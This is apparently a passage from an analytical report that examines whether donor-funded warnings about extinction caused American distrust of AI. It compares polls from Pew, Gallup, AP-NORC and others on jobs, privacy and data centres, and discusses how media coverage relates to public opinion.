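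*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a more direct test of whether it matters who is speaking. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults read a social media post about one of two kinds of AI risk. The post came from scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media, a science influencer or an AI. The description gives no results. Each of the 12 groups had only about 53 people, so the experiment could detect only large differences.

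### Was public distrust manufactured?

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist donors and cited Weiss-Blatt's research on their spending, according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). As evidence that the spending had influenced public opinion, he pointed to a poll in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

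Coefficient Giving told Roytburg that AI has "enormous potential to accelerate science" but also poses unprecedented risks. It said it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. It defended the purpose of the grants but didn't address whether they changed public opinion.

The comparison with China can't show that the donors' money changed Americans' minds about AI. If Americans would have been as positive as the Chinese without it, the money must have changed the minds of 44 people in every 100, more than half of the 83 who would have been positive. No experiment on AI warnings has found an effect nearly that large. The two countries also differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticise a technology their government promotes. A column in The Manila Times (2026) suggests that people are more positive about AI where they trust the government to regulate it. Doubt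 about AI also isn't limited to the United States. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025, and only 31 percent were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

Sacks offered a second explanation in March 2026, when he said AI executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public", according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026). Both explanations could be partly true, but whatever share of the fear the executives caused can't also be attributed to the donors.

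Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and job losses rather than extinction. Recent polls largely support him, though the leading worries vary. If funded warnings about extinction were the main source of distrust, people should mostly fear extinction.

Jobs are a recurring concern, and *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of workers told Gallup they worried about technology making their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. In *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey from February, 71 percent expected AI to make their personal information less secure. About half of adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, yet 40 percent expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years and only 16 percent expected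 it to help. Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic, although younger people use AI more. Unfamiliarity alone therefore does not explain the distrust, but young people may also see more online campaigns about AI.

Data centres give people something visible to object to. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports that seven in ten adults opposed having one nearby, and 48 percent of all adults were strongly opposed. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*, found that the share who were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 41 to 53 percent in a year. They interviewed a Virginia man who had driven past rows of data centres and worried about their electricity use, though he also thought they helped the country compete.

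The wording of a poll can act as a frame. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 percent supported a local data centre and 28 percent opposed it, a very different result from Gallup's. Support fell to 23 percent if the centre would add $5 a month to energy bills.

The public's interest in controlling AI gives Sacks's claim some support. In an AP-NORC poll from late September 2026, about eight in ten Americans said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. But "human control" covers much more than preventing extinction. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press mentioned both "Terminator" and self-driving trucks, and said his main concern was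 jobs, including his own.

Donors have probably made some people more worried about extinction, since they pay for messages similar to the headlines that raised this worry in Hoes and Gilardi's study. The evidence doesn't support the much larger claim that donors created most of the public's distrust.

### When coverage and opinion move together

Even if distrust and alarming coverage rose in the same month, the coverage might not be the cause. Suppose a bank replaces 5,000 employees with AI. Newspapers publish a hundred articles about it, and the employees tell their families and friends. Worry about AI would rise along with the coverage even if nobody read the articles. Editors may also publish more about AI because readers are already worried.

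Researchers and companies sometimes claim that framing changes opinion on the basis of evidence that doesn't show it. CARMA noted that companies were presenting AI as trustworthy more often while global public trust rose from 26 to 30 percent, and took this as a sign that the messages were beginning to work. People could equally have come to trust AI more because they had used better products. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* says long-term research confirms that changes in the tone of coverage influence the public, but the study it cites analysed the New York Times's coverage and did not examine its effect on readers.

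Polls taken before and after the warnings of September 2026 allow a rough test. In February, 63 percent of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent gave a similar answer to AP-NORC in late September, after weeks of stories about extinction. The coverage doesn't seem to have caused a large change on this question. But the polls aren't directly comparable, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of three answers about the pace. A better test would have asked the same people the same question in August and October, along with which stories they had seen in between.
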